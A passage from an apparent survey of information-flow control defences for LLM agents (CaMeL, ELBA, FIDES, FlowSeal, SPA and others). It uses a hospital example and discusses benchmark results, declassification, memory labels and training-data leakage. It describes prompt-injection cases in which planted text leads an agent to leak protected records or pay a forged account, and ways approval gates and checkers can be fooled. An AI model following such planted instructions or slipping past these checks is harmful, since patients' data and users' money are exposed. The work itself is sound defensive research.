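Garby and colleagues reran CaMeL on AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks in 2026, three times each. With policy checks off, it completed 66.7% of runs with GPT-5.2 and 70.8% with MiMo-v2.5. With checks on, it completed 37.5% with either model and blocked every attack in the runs that finished. They also showed that most of the banking attacks don't test the policies. In 97 of the 144 combinations of task and attack, the attacker needs a tool or file that the user's task would never call for, so a plan written in advance is enough to defeat the attack.

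*Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026) describes ELBA, a system in which the agent writes programs in Haskell, a language whose types can specify which effects a program may have, such as writing to a file. Before running a program, ELBA checks it against the permitted type and rejects it if it doesn't match. For information flow, ELBA uses LIO, an existing Haskell library that raises a program's label as the program reads data and checks the label before each output.

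ELBA doesn't require the whole plan in advance. A program can fetch data and pass it to a subagent, which reads it and writes the next program under the same rules or stricter ones. The subagent can return its result in a sealed, labelled form, so the main agent can pass it on without reading it. Unlike a quarantined model, the subagent keeps its tools, but the labels limit what it can do with them after it has read untrusted text.

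Zhou and colleagues compared ELBA with CaMeL on AgentDojo's 21 messaging tasks, with one attempt per task.

| Model | CaMeL, checks on | ELBA, checks on | CaMeL, checks off | ELBA, checks off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 18 |
| Opus 4.8 | 6 | 9 | 16 | 16 |
| GPT 5.4 | 5 | 10 | 17 | 16 |
| Sonnet 5 | 4 | 8 | 13 | 14 |

ELBA completed up to twice as many tasks as CaMeL under policy checks, but took about three times as long to run. The comparison covered only 21 tasks, so the exact size of the advantage is uncertain, but ELBA also completed more tasks in the larger set of runs under attack. With Opus 4.7, for example, ELBA completed 50 to 52 of 105 tasks, depending on the type of attack, while CaMeL completed 22 to 24.

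Both systems resisted all 105 standard attacks with every model, even with checks off, so these attacks no longer test a defence well when it is used with current models. Zhou and colleagues therefore simulated a worst case in which any subagent that read an injected instruction obeyed it. Up to 42% of the attacks succeeded with checks off, but none of 735 succeeded with any model once checks were on. With checks on, the agents completed 40% to 48% of their tasks.

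### Tasks that remain out of reach

Even ELBA left more than half of the messaging tasks unfinished with checks on. The hardest ones to recover require an agent to take consequential actions based on text that a stranger could have written. In one AgentDojo task, the user asks the agent to pay a bill by following the instructions in a file. A quarantined model can extract the amount and the account number, but an attacker who can edit the file can change both. Limiting the answer's format doesn't help, because a fraudulent account number has the same format as a real one.

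The two successful attacks on the LLMbda agent were of this kind, and Garby and colleagues note that one on CaMeL was too. Without the power to endorse untrusted data, the LLMbda agent resisted the attack but could no longer make the legitimate payment. The labels show only that a stranger could have edited the file, so the agent needs someone with the authority to accept the file's contents as genuine before paying the bill.

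## Releasing protected data on purpose

An example of endorsement is accepting a file as genuine even though a stranger could have edited it. Hospitals also need to relax confidentiality rules in a similar way, which is called declassification. Chen cannot choose a safe drug for Bob without knowing his allergies and kidney function, but both are in the record that Chen may not read.

An email containing them fails the permitted-flow rule, and nothing the agent reads afterwards can change that. *APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026) proves this for its own label system, where reading more data can only shrink the set of permitted readers. The release stays blocked until something outside the model authorises it, transforms the data or supplies a missing label.

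### Who may release what

In *Declassification*, Sabelfeld and Sands classify release rules by what information is released, who releases it, where in the system and when. A rule that settles only one of these is easy to abuse. For example, if a rule lets a shop's log show any four digits of a card number but doesn't say who picks them, an attacker can ask for a different four at each purchase and collect the whole number. A rule for Chen might therefore let Bob's allergy list and latest kidney test leave through the hospital's referral program, once Bob has agreed and while the referral is open.

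CamFlow gives the power to release data to a few approved programs, which act as gates. In the medical research example from Pasquier and colleagues, patient records sit in a private cloud and the research database in a public one. Data gets from one to the other as follows:

1. A consent checker selects records for a particular study, confirms that each patient agreed, and adds the integrity tag "consent" to its output.
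2. The anonymiser accepts only data with that tag. It removes identifying details, replaces the secrecy tag "personal" with "research", and adds the integrity tag "anon".
3. The database accepts only data that has both integrity tags.

If a bug sends records straight from the consent checker to the database, the flow rule rejects them because they lack "anon". The hospital can focus on checking the two gates, since the other programs cannot change the labels.

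A gate for an agent must also handle releases that a model proposes. *APPA* ties each approval to one exact call, including its recipient and text. The approval does not change any labels or authorize the agent's next call. A person, a fixed rule or another model can give the approval, within limits that the hospital sets beforehand. *Agent libOS* (2026) also ties a release to particular versions of the source data, so an approval to send Monday's kidney result does not cover Tuesday's. *Agent libOS* does not control what a recipient does with the data after delivery.

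*Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (2026) describes a similarly narrow gate for untrusted values. The paper calls this declassification, but it amounts to endorsement. A model may propose a value, such as a time interval or a file path, but trusted code must put it into a standard form, check it against the policy and issue it for one named field. The gate never accepts a free-text explanation and, like FIDES's yes/no answers, limits how much can pass through.

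### Keeping outsiders away from the decision

An attacker can exploit a legitimate gate by influencing what the agent sends through it. Suppose the hospital lets the agent send Chen up to three items from Bob's record that are relevant to the referral. The gate checks that Bob has agreed to the referral, that Chen is the recipient and that the agent is sending no more than three items. The agent then reads the web page about Bob's condition, where the attacker has planted a line saying that kidney specialists always need the patient's psychiatric history. The agent includes the psychiatric notes in its three items, and the gate lets them through.

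Robust declassification rules this out. *A Calculus for Flow-Limited Authorization* (2021) defines it as a condition under which attackers can influence neither the decision to disclose nor the choice of what to disclose. *Security Properties through the Lens of Modal Logic* (2023) illustrates the difference with two tiny programs, in which p is public, s is secret and u is untrusted:

```
p := s
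if u = 1 then p := s
```

The first program always releases its secret, so it is robust even if the release is unwise. The second isn't robust because whoever controls u decides whether the release happens.

To state the condition more formally, let v(s, a) be everything the attacker sees when the secret is s and the attack is a. A program is robust if, for any two secrets s₁ and s₂ and any two attacks a and b,

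v(s₁, a) = v(s₂, a) implies v(s₁, b) = v(s₂, b)

The test requires that if an attacker can't tell two secrets apart with one attack, they can't do so with any other. The hospital's gate fails because with a harmless web page, Chen's email looks the same whatever the psychiatric notes contain, but once the page includes the planted line, the email depends on what the notes say.

The gate should check the integrity of the request as well as its contents, and refuse unless the decision to release, the recipient and the selection of items all come from trusted data. FIDES can meet this condition by having the planner choose the items while the web page is still hidden in a variable. Costa and colleagues note that their trusted-action rule, used without the permitted-flow rule, gives a form of robust declassification.

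Endorsement weakens the protection. *Nonmalleable Information Flow* (2017) points out that once a program has endorsed data, that data can freely influence later releases, so the paper proves robust declassification only for programs that endorse nothing. LLMbda, the agent language from Garby and colleagues, keeps an endorsed value untrusted if untrusted data caused the program to reach the endorsement. A planted line therefore cannot cause its own endorsement, but it can still become trusted when a trusted plan endorses the file that contains it.

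### Counting the approvals

The simplest gate is a person. The agent shows Ada the blocked email, and Ada approves it or doesn't. Kolluri and colleagues measure how often an agent has to ask. For each completed task t, let v(t) be the number of tool calls that fail the policy check and so need approval. With n tasks in total, they define two measures:

approval load = Σ v(t), summed over completed tasks

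TCR@k = (number of completed tasks with v(t) ≤ k) / n

TCR@0 is therefore the share of tasks the agent finishes without asking anyone. The results below are averages over five runs of OpenAI's o3-mini on AgentDojo. The agent without labels asks before every consequential call, and the others ask only when a call fails the policy check.

| Agent | Approval load | Tasks completed without approval |
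|---|---|---|
| No labels | 48.2 | 24.3% |
| Simple loop with labels | 32.4 | 35.5% |
| FIDES | 18.8 | 50.1% |
| Prudentia | about 17 | 59.1% |

With the newer o4-mini, Prudentia needed 19.2 approvals and FIDES 36.8, though FIDES completed slightly more tasks (75.7% against 73.2%).

Part of Prudentia's advantage comes from letting the planner choose whether to ask for an endorsement. When it needs to read a hidden email, it can ask Ada to endorse the contents. If she agrees, the conversation stays trusted, so ten jobs listed in the email need one approval instead of ten. If the planner expects no consequential calls afterwards, it can open the email without asking. On data-dependent tasks, this choice reduced the approval load by a factor of up to 2.5. Kolluri and colleagues left out a matching option to declassify data because whether a disclosure is appropriate depends on the situation.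 Ada therefore has to separately approve each disclosure that fails the check.

One endorsement can authorise disclosures that Ada never considered, because Prudentia lets the agent send data out whenever the context is trusted. If Ada endorses an email without noticing an eleventh job planted in it, the agent can carry out that job and send confidential data to a stranger without asking her again. A hospital can prevent this by always requiring permitted flow, but this requires more approvals.

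The benchmark doesn't measure that risk. Kolluri and colleagues count approvals on tasks without attacks and assume that a person would approve the legitimate calls and stop the injected ones.

### How well people review

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives reason to doubt that assumption. Claude Code users approved 97% of permission prompts. Most of those commands were probably safe, so Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, replacing one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

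Anthropic published these figures to support replacing the prompts with an automatic classifier, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers also had less to lose than Ada would, because they were working in a test environment. Even so, the decline over a session suggests that people make better decisions when they see fewer prompts. Reducing the number of prompts wouldn't be enough on its own, since about five in six testers missed the danger even early on.

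The content of a prompt matters too. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that user review contributed to 105 of 290 reported problems with agents and files. In 80 of them, users had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt gave them too little information. For example, approving a routine-looking prompt to run "python3 setup.py" runs whatever code the script contains. A request to "send #summary to Chen" would be just as uninformative. Ada needs to see the text, the recipient and which documents the text came from. Kolluri and colleagues suggest showing labels and origins, because an attacker cannot alter them, but they did not build such a display.

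Many people avoid repeated prompts by granting permanent permission. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) warns that this silently widens what the system trusts. According to Anthropic, 62% of Claude Code users had at some point turned off the permission checks or chosen "don't ask again" for shell commands. If Ada granted permanent permission for emails to Chen, the agent could send him anything in the record, not just the one kidney result she meant to share.

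### FlowSeal's two layers

A hospital could instead let a model judge routine releases and involve people only in the remaining cases. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (September 2026) presents FlowSeal, a system that does this. In the attacks it studies, a recipient seeks data without permission by making ordinary requests to the agent, with no planted instructions. The requests disguise disclosure as routine work, so the agent does not treat it as a privacy decision. Defences written into the agent's prompt fail because the agent never applies them.

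FlowSeal's cooperative layer consists of a prompt and four functions that let the agent list protected records, check who owns them, request consent and test a draft. An agent that has been fooled may ignore this layer. The mandatory layer is ordinary code that intercepts every attempt to write or share. It allows messages to trusted recipients and blocks messages to blacklisted ones. All other messages go to the separate SAFE-or-BLOCKED model, which checks them against the records the recipient isn't permitted to see.

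The researchers ran 105 scenarios three times each, and models graded the results. Under their three new attacks, an elaborate prompt-based defence leaked 43.8% to 75.6% of the protected items, while FlowSeal leaked 0.5% to 2.3%. FlowSeal leaked at most 3.3% under any attack they tried. They also repeated one of the attacks with parts of FlowSeal removed or altered.

| Version of FlowSeal | Protected items leaked | Harmless tasks completed |
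|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.5% | 72.4% |
| Without the guidance in the prompt | 8.8% | 74.4% |
| Without the interceptor | 28.4% | 81.2% |
| Checker always answers BLOCKED | 1.3% | 0% |
| Checker always answers SAFE | 24.9% | 79.4% |

The interceptor guarantees that the check takes place, but the release still depends on a model's judgement, so FlowSeal's confidentiality theorem excludes cases where the checker wrongly returns SAFE. The proposed message can also contain text that an outsider wrote, so a planted instruction might reach the checker. The study excludes prompt injection, so its results don't show whether the release decision is robust in the sense described above.

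The harmless tasks required no protected information, so a separate test matters more for Chen, who should receive the part of Bob's record that Bob wants to share. In this test, the agent was supposed to share the records, and their owner would consent if asked. FlowSeal is good at withholding data, but here it disclosed only 32.7% of the items it should have, compared with 61.0% to 85.6% for four prompt-based defences. The researchers attribute this to the agent asking for consent less often, with 0.71 requests per run against 0.92 to 1.01 for the others. However, requests fell by less than a third while disclosures fell by roughly half or more, so some releases probably also failed after the owner had agreed.

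The study also says that FIDES leaves all policy enforcement to the language model and is therefore vulnerable to the same attacks, though the researchers did not run FIDES in their comparison. That claim does not match Costa and colleagues' algorithm, in which ordinary code checks the policy before each tool call and the model cannot skip the check. If Chen persuaded a FIDES agent to copy Bob's diagnosis onto a shared page, the permitted-flow rule would still block the write, provided the hospital had listed the page's readers correctly and made the rule mandatory. FIDES relies less on a model at this point than FlowSeal does, since its basic rules never use a model to judge whether a text is safe to release.

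### Leaks that pass every check

Both systems depend on someone labelling the data correctly. In one of FlowSeal's failures, the agent disclosed a health detail that nobody had registered as protected. The checker missed it because it compares messages only with registered records. FIDES would fail in the same way if Ada typed Bob's diagnosis into a calendar that the hospital had labelled public, because the permitted-flow rule would let the agent email the entry to anyone.

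*APPA* handles missing labels more cautiously. It marks data from an unlabelled tool as unknown and blocks a release that depends on it until an approved program supplies a label. This protects against a forgotten label but not an overly permissive one, which the proof assumes the program never assigns.

A gate can also be too broad. Pasquier and colleagues give the example of an anonymiser whose output can still identify patients. If it removes Bob's name but leaves his birth date, postcode and rare diagnosis, the data still has the "consent" and "anon" tags and enters the research database without breaking a rule.

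FlowSeal's published algorithm has a similar weakness. When an owner consents to share records, the system adds the recipient to the trusted set. The accompanying text limits sharing to the records the owner agreed to share, but the algorithm allows any message to a trusted recipient without checking which records the message draws on. If a developer implemented the algorithm as written, Bob's consent to share one kidney result with Chen would allow the system to send Bob's whole record to Chen.

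A log cannot show such a leak as a violation, because the system permitted every step, but it can help trace the leak once someone notices the harm. In CamFlow, an investigator can follow the recorded flows back from the database and use the order of events to rule out routes that were not complete when the data arrived. If the remaining route passes through the anonymiser, the hospital knows to repair it and can look up which other patients' records went through it.

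Wrong labels are harder to investigate. A search for everything tagged "bob" will miss the calendar entry, so the investigator has to start from the entry and trace what read it. Even that may fail, because CamFlow lets operators save space by leaving unlabelled items out of the log. If the hospital uses that option, a record that never received a label can leave without appearing in the log.

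## Data that persists in memory, caches and trained weights

Bob's data usually outlasts the task that used it. Ada's agent may have saved a note about him, the hospital's search software may have indexed the note, and the company that runs the model may have kept the prompt. Weeks later, one of these copies can reach Chen in a conversation where Bob's record was never opened. The label therefore has to stay with each copy for as long as the copy exists.

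| Where Bob's data remains | What has to carry the label | What can happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's saved notes | Each note, including those the model wrote | A later session treats the note as public and emails it to Chen |
| A retrieval index, from which the agent fetches relevant passages | Each passage and its embedding | A search on Chen's behalf returns part of the record |
| The provider's prompt cache, which stores computed values so that the model need not process the same text twice | Each cached stretch of text | Another customer can infer from a fast response that someone has already sent the same text |
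| The provider's logs | Each stored prompt and answer | Staff who may not open the record read it in a log |
| A training set | The trained model and everything it writes | The model repeats Bob's details to any user |

*Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) warns that leaks between sessions become the default when an agent's memory has no mandatory labels.

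### Restoring a label with a saved note

NeuroTaint, the detector that examines an agent's log after a run, can follow data from one session to another. Cai and colleagues demonstrate this with an agent that keeps its notes in Mem0, a memory tool:

1. On the first day, the agent reads a confidential forecast that puts revenue from a project called Atlas at $84.6 million, and saves it.
2. NeuroTaint stores the source's label in the note's metadata and saves its provenance graph to disk.
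3. Three days later, a user asks for an operations report. NeuroTaint reloads the graph.
4. The agent retrieves the note, and NeuroTaint reattaches the label.
5. The agent writes a report that includes the figure. NeuroTaint then runs the same influence tests that it uses within a session, and reports a flow.

NeuroTaint does not raise an alarm when the agent only retrieves the note, because the agent may never use it. In the benchmark, NeuroTaint missed only two of the 30 flows that crossed sessions or agents. Its recall was lowest on Mem0, where it found seven of ten flows. It requires a similarity of 0.85 for retrieved text instead of the usual 0.60, so it is more likely to miss a heavily reworded note.

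Cai and colleagues say that FIDES missed 25 flows of this kind because its labels disappear when a session ends. However, Costa and colleagues' rules for FIDES give a saved file the label of the conversation that produced it. The label disappears only if the storage software fails to keep it, so a hospital can fix the problem in the storage software without changing the flow rules.

Storage software can also keep a wrong label. For example, if the agent summarises a planted web page and saves the summary under its own name, a digital signature on the note would prove only that the agent wrote it. *MemLineage* (Ouyang and Hou, 2026) therefore signs each note together with a list of the notes it came from, and estimates how strongly each one influenced it. It treats a note as untrusted if a chain of strong influences connects it to an outside source. In a banking test with a deliberately vulnerable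 agent, attacks succeeded in all six cases when the notes had only signatures and in none with MemLineage.

The estimates can fail when an agent rewrites a note repeatedly. In one of Ouyang and Hou's simulations, the first link has a strength of 0.9 and each later link is 30% weaker, so the fifth has a strength of 0.9 × 0.7⁴, or about 0.22. With a cut-off of 0.3, the untrusted label would remain through four rewritings and be lost at the fifth. The join has no cut-off, so it keeps the label however many times the agent rewrites the note.

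### Summaries, embeddings and search results

*Audience-Bound Persistent Memory* (Liu, 2026) labels each memory with the people present when the agent recorded it. A summary's audience is the intersection of its sources' audiences, as with the reader sets in FIDES. The system can also split material from Bob's record and the referral letter into two notes, one visible to Bob and the other to Chen, so that both remain useful.

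Before each model call, the system identifies the people in the conversation, V. It lets the model see a memory only if

V ⊆ A

for at least one of the memory's authorised audiences A. Suppose Bob's kidney result has the audience {Ada, Bob}, and an authorised person grants access to {Ada, Chen}. The agent may now use the result with either Bob or Chen, but not in a meeting with both, because neither audience contains all three people. A summary of the result does not inherit the grant, since the summary might outlast it. If the system cannot identify someone in the conversation, it uses only public memories.

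Liu tested the rule on 10,000 synthetic conversation histories. None of the 200,000 contexts the system assembled contained a forbidden item, while a search by relevance alone put forbidden items into 82% of its contexts. The rule guarantees the absence of forbidden items if the software works, so the effect on search quality is more informative. The labelled system found 97% of the evidence that users were entitled to see. The unrestricted search found 67%, because facts about other people crowded out the right ones. The test histories included such facts on purpose, so the gain may be smaller in a real office.

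An embedding needs the same label as its text because it is computed from that text. If Chen could query the embeddings of Bob's record, he could search for "Bob has diabetes" and then "Bob has epilepsy" and see which scored higher. A search that hides the record can still reveal a little about it. Liu's system removes forbidden items before ranking the rest, but it ranks them using word counts from the whole index, so a hidden record can slightly change the order of the permitted results. Preventing this would require separate word counts for each audience.

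### SPA

*SPA* describes an agent that can reuse results from earlier requests without showing them to its planner. In the paper's main example, a user asks the agent on Monday to save the details of an invoice from Acme, and on Tuesday asks it to pay the invoice. If an attacker has changed the account number on the invoice, the agent can pay the wrong person without following any planted instruction.

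SPA stores each result in three places: one for the value, one for its label and one for a description that the planner may read. The planner writes the description before any tool runs, so it contains nothing from the invoice. On Tuesday, the planner reads the description and writes a complete plan, including a step that retrieves the stored account number. Ordinary software then works out the labels for the whole plan:

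label(retrieved value) = stored label ⊔ label of the decision to retrieve it

The software rejects the plan because the account number is untrusted and the payment tool requires trusted input. This happens before any tool runs, so the refusal cannot depend on the contents of the data. SPA also rules out leaks through implicit flows, like the one in Fenton's program. It gives each step inside a branch the label of the condition that controls it, and it prevents later steps from using values created inside the branch.

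AgentDojo resets the agent after each task, so it cannot test memory. The researchers split its 97 tasks into sequences of two to five requests in which later requests depend on earlier results. They ran these sequences with GPT-5.4 nano, a small model.

| What the planner sees | Label checks | Tasks completed without attack | Successful attacks | Saved results retrieved when needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
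| Descriptions and values | off | 65.9% | 0.6% | 92.9% |
| Descriptions only | off | 62.5% | 0.3% | 95.4% |
| Descriptions only | on | 35.3% | 0.2% | 89.9% |

The last column leaves out cases in which the earlier request had saved nothing to retrieve. Including them lowers the figure for the complete system to 73.4%.

Hiding the saved values from the planner lowered task performance by only 3.4 percentage points, so a planner can often choose the right memory from a description. The label checks lowered it by another 27 points, mostly because many legitimate tasks use outside data in a consequential action. The results are much weaker evidence about security, because fewer than 1% of attacks succeeded even when the planner could read every saved value, and *SPA* acknowledges that the attack barely tests instructions that lie dormant in memory. With checks on, the benchmark also counted two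 attacks as successful although SPA had rejected the plan.

### Deleting the record and its copies

If Bob asks the hospital to delete his record, the hospital must also find everything derived from it. *Practical Whole-System Provenance Capture* points out that this requires tracking how documents relate to one another. The hospital follows the edges of the provenance graph from Bob's record to the agent's notes, their embeddings and any summaries. It can then delete each of these or, if a summary also used the referral letter, regenerate the summary from the letter alone. If Bob withdraws Chen's access, the hospital can use the same search to find which labels to change.

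Keeping a model from using a copy is easier than erasing the copy. Liu's system keeps every memory derived from a revoked source out of later model calls, but the text may remain on disk. The hospital's graph covers only the hospital's own systems, so it can show that the agent sent a prompt to the model's provider, but not whether the provider still has a copy in its cache or logs.

A record can keep affecting an agent through stored data that doesn't contain the record's text. If the record led the agent to save "always suggest the North clinic", deleting the record leaves that preference in place. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) notes that developers can delete entries from a retrieval store, but that no method yet guarantees this removes the entries' influence.

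### Why the label on a trained model is nearly useless

Training adjusts a model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, and any training document can affect any of them. By the join rule, the weights may go only to people who can read every document in the training set. If the hospital trains a model on the records of Bob and another of Ada's patients, Ada is the only permitted user. If it adds the record of another doctor's patient, nobody may use the model. *Rethinking Privacy in Machine Learning Pipelines from an Information Flow Control Perspective* (Wutschitz, Köpf and colleagues, 2023) also concludes that only users with access to the whole dataset, if there are any, can safely use a model trained on all of it.

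The FIDES formula for an answer's label has no term for the model's weights, so the weights count as public and trusted. A hospital that trained the model on patient records would need to add the weights' label to the join in the formula, and every answer would then carry the restrictions of the entire training set.

The label is overcautious for most documents, because models memorise only part of their training data. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) cites estimates that they memorise between 0.1% and 10% of training sequences. Repeated data is more likely to be memorised. In *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026) inserted email addresses and phone numbers into the data used to fine-tune (further train) four small models. They then prompted each model with the text that preceded a value and checked whether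 it produced the value. Two models produced at least half of the values that had appeared ten times. A third model did so for values that had appeared 50 times, and the fourth never reached half.

A hospital cannot use such tests to rule out memorisation. If one attack fails, a better one might still succeed, and Noor and colleagues found that common statistical privacy scores do not reliably identify which values an attacker can extract. A successful attack does not necessarily show memorisation either. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) used a published extraction method to make Llama 2 13B reproduce a famous hockey quotation. The same method also produced a basketball player's statement from the 2026 NBA Finals, long after the model's training ended. To show memorisation, a test has to compare the model's results on training text with its results on similar text it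 has never seen.

Researchers also disagree about whether the weights of a model that has memorised data contain a copy of it. *VaultGemma* (2025), from Google, describes a model as able to generate its training data in certain cases, but declines to say that it contains a copy. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* argues that memorised data is in the model whether or not anyone can extract it. On the second view, deleting Bob's file while keeping a model that memorised it leaves a copy in use.

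### A separate model for each audience

The hospital could limit a model's training data to documents that all the model's intended users may read. *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control* (Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues, 2025) proposes this rule, which Microsoft uses in Copilot Tuning, a product for training models on company data. If the customer names the users, the software collects every document that all of them may read. Otherwise, it looks for a combination of users and documents that makes the model useful to many people.

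Suppose 200 staff may read 1,000 treatment guidelines, and ten of them may also read 300 kidney-clinic files. A model trained on the guidelines covers 200 × 1,000 = 200,000 pairs of user and document. Adding the clinic's files leaves only ten permitted users and 13,000 pairs. Microsoft's method picks the option that covers more pairs, so it would leave out the clinic's files. Finding the exact best combination is computationally hard, so the software tries only the reader lists already on documents and adds anyone else who may read the same material.

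Training a model for every possible group is impractical, because even ten employees form 1,023 groups. Adapters, which are small sets of extra weights attached to an unchanged shared base model, reduce the training needed. *AdapterSwap* (2024) trains one adapter on each portion of the data and gives it that portion's access rules. If Bob withdraws his record, the hospital has to discard or retrain only the adapter trained on it.

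*Information Flow Control in Machine Learning through Modular Model Architecture* (Tiwari, Gururangan and colleagues, 2023) builds the separation between security domains into the model itself. Each module is trained on data from one domain, and only the modules allowed by the access policy run for a given user. The design slowed the model by only 1.9%. *FlexOlmo* (2025) also lets data owners train modules separately and exclude them later without retraining the rest.

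These designs still require an adapter or module for every set of access rules, and *Activation-Space Anchored Access Control for Multi-Class Permission Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the cost and upkeep grow with the number of roles. The system must also choose the adapter reliably. In *Tokenized Key-Gated Adapter Routing* (2026), a small trained network recognises a user's authorisation token and selects one adapter. Ordinary software that checked the user's permissions directly would avoid relying on a model to make that choice.

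### Differential privacy as a limit on influence

Differential privacy limits how much any one training example can change the resulting model. Let D and D′ be two datasets that differ in one example, and let f(D) be the model that training produces from D. Training is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every set S of possible models,

Pr[f(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[f(D′) ∈ S] + δ

Smaller values of ε and δ give stronger protection. Wutschitz and colleagues explain that ε = δ = 0 amounts to noninterference, provided that each person may read the data they contributed. But at zero, the model learns nothing from the private data. Larger values let some information through, so before the model is released, someone with the authority to declassify the data must decide that the limit is strict enough.

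The usual method of differentially private training limits each example's effect on the weights and adds random noise. Google used it to train VaultGemma, an open model with a billion parameters, with ε = 2. Ignoring the tiny δ, this means that adding or removing one example can make any outcome at most e² (about 7.4) times as likely. *VaultGemma* reports no detectable memorisation in about a million samples. However, the model scored 11.2 on a test of factual knowledge, while an ordinary Google model of similar size scored 39.8. Its overall performance was similar to that of models from about five years earlier.

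VaultGemma's guarantee applies to a sequence of 1,024 tokens, not to a person. If Bob's record filled ten sequences, the combined limit would be ε = 20, which allows a factor of about 485 million. Hospital data adds to the problem because letters, test reports and emails repeat the same facts. Bhatt and colleagues argue that protecting whole groups of related records would make a model too inaccurate to use.

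Actual protection can be stronger than the formal guarantee. When Noor and colleagues fine-tuned their models with ε = 5, they extracted none of the planted values, even those that appeared 50 times. The formal limit for 50 copies is ε = 250, which is too weak to be useful. The result is encouraging for email addresses and phone numbers in small models, but a hospital can't treat it as a guarantee against other attacks.

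### Keeping labelled data out of training

The simplest safeguard is to treat a training set as a sink whose recipients are all the model's future users. The permitted-flow rule then blocks Bob's record from the training set of any model that someone outside {Bob, Ada} will use. The agent can still retrieve the record while working for Ada, and the record's label then applies only to that conversation.

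Wutschitz and colleagues compared this approach with training. They gave GPT-3 the first quarter of a scientific abstract and measured its perplexity on the rest, where a lower score means better predictions. On 50 abstracts, the public model scored 10.2 and a model fine-tuned on the whole collection scored 9.97. Models fine-tuned only on articles that the abstract's authors could read scored 8.39, and retrieving passages from those articles scored 7.77. Those articles included the one the abstract came from, which made the task easier for the last two methods.

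Bhatt and colleagues still see a need for training, arguing that it teaches a model a company's specialised knowledge more effectively than retrieval and allows shorter, cheaper prompts. For patient records, the case for retrieval is stronger, because the hospital can change a label or delete a document without retraining the model. A ban on training must also cover logs. Enforcing the ban depends on labels, so it fails if the provider copies old prompts into a training set without them.

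### Leaving nothing behind

An agent that retained nothing would not need labels that persist between tasks. *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference for Problems Currently Infeasible* (Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues, 2025) calls a model stateless if it cannot memorise, learn or otherwise retain anything from the data it processes, so each answer depends only on the fixed weights and the current input.

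For Ada's agent, the operator would have to erase the conversation, hidden variables, temporary files, saved notes and index entries after each task. It would also have to clear the prompt cache, any logged text and the values left in the memory of the graphics processors (GPUs) that ran the model. This would also erase useful information, such as Ada's preferences and unfinished work. An email the agent had already sent would remain in Chen's mailbox.

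Comparing cryptographic fingerprints of the weights from before and after the task is a fairly easy way to show that they have not changed. Showing that no other copy exists is much harder, because a search can only cover the places someone thought to look. According to Shumailov and colleagues, the security features of Nvidia's H100 and H200 GPUs provided no way to ensure statelessness, so operators had to isolate the machines and take burdensome steps such as switching them off and on again. The hospital can do this with its own machines, but it needs hardware evidence to confirm that a remote provider has done the same.

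Complete erasure would also destroy the evidence of where Bob's data went. The hospital can keep a log outside the part it erases that records document identifiers and labels instead of text. This log needs its own label, as CamFlow's does, and a deletion date.

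## Enforcing flow rules in the operating system

FIDES and CaMeL check an agent's tool calls, which works only if each call shows what it will do. Many agents have a tool that runs any command on the computer. If Ada's agent uses it to run a script, the call contains little more than the script's name. The script can then start other programs, open files and contact outside servers without any of these actions passing through the agent framework.

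A FIDES developer could declare that the command tool may read and write everything the agent's account can reach. The label rules would then be sound, but every command's result would carry the labels of every file the account can reach, and the agent could send almost nothing afterwards. A more precise label requires knowing which files each command opened.

To open a file, start another program or use the network, a program has to send a request, known as a system call, to the kernel, the core of the operating system. The kernel therefore has information about these operations whether the request comes from the agent or from a script three steps removed from it. For this reason, *ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proposes writing rules close to the agent's task but enforcing them in the kernel.

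### Asbestos, HiStar and Flume

Operating systems that enforce flow rules predate AI agents. Efstathopoulos, Krohn and colleagues (2005), in *Labels and Event Processes in the Asbestos Operating System*, built a kernel that labels every process and raises a process's label when that process receives a message from a more restricted one. A web server on such a system soon collects the labels of all its users and can no longer reply to any user. Asbestos solves this by letting one program keep a separate labelled compartment for each user, which takes about one and a half pages of memory per user.

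*Making Information Flow Explicit in HiStar* (Zeldovich, Boyd-Wickizer and colleagues, 2006) uses the example of a virus scanner, which resembles an agent in some ways. The scanner has to read a user's private files and start many helper programs to decode them, and its updater needs the network. In HiStar, the scanner must take on the label of the private files before it can read them. Its helpers inherit the label, and nothing with that label can pass data to the updater or the network. Only a 110-line wrapper can remove the label, which it does to show the user the scan result. The user has to trust the kernel and the wrapper, but not the scanner's 40,000 lines of code.

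Asbestos and HiStar were new operating systems, so few people could adopt them. Krohn, Yip and colleagues (2007), in *Information Flow Control for Standard OS Abstractions*, brought the idea to ordinary Linux with a system called Flume. If Bob has private files, Flume guarantees four things about any program he does not trust:

1. If the program reads Bob's files, it has Bob's tag.
2. A program with the tag can write only to files and processes that also have it.
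3. The program cannot remove the tag.
4. A program with the tag cannot use a channel that Flume does not control, such as the network.

Together these guarantees keep Bob's data inside the system, no matter how many programs handle it. Krohn and colleagues tested Flume on a wiki with 91,000 lines of code and had to change about a thousand of them. The wiki ran 43% slower when people read pages and 34% slower when they edited them. Flume depends on the whole Linux kernel working correctly, so its trusted computing base is many times larger than that of HiStar or Asbestos.

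In *Noninterference for a Practical DIFC-Based Operating System*, Krohn and Tromer later proved noninterference for a mathematical model of Flume. The proof does not cover Flume's code or the hardware. They also explain why a Flume process must request a label before receiving restricted data. If labels rise automatically, as in Asbestos, an observer can learn something from a label that did not rise. Fenton's program leaks through its skipped assignment in the same way.

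### CamFlow's kernel module

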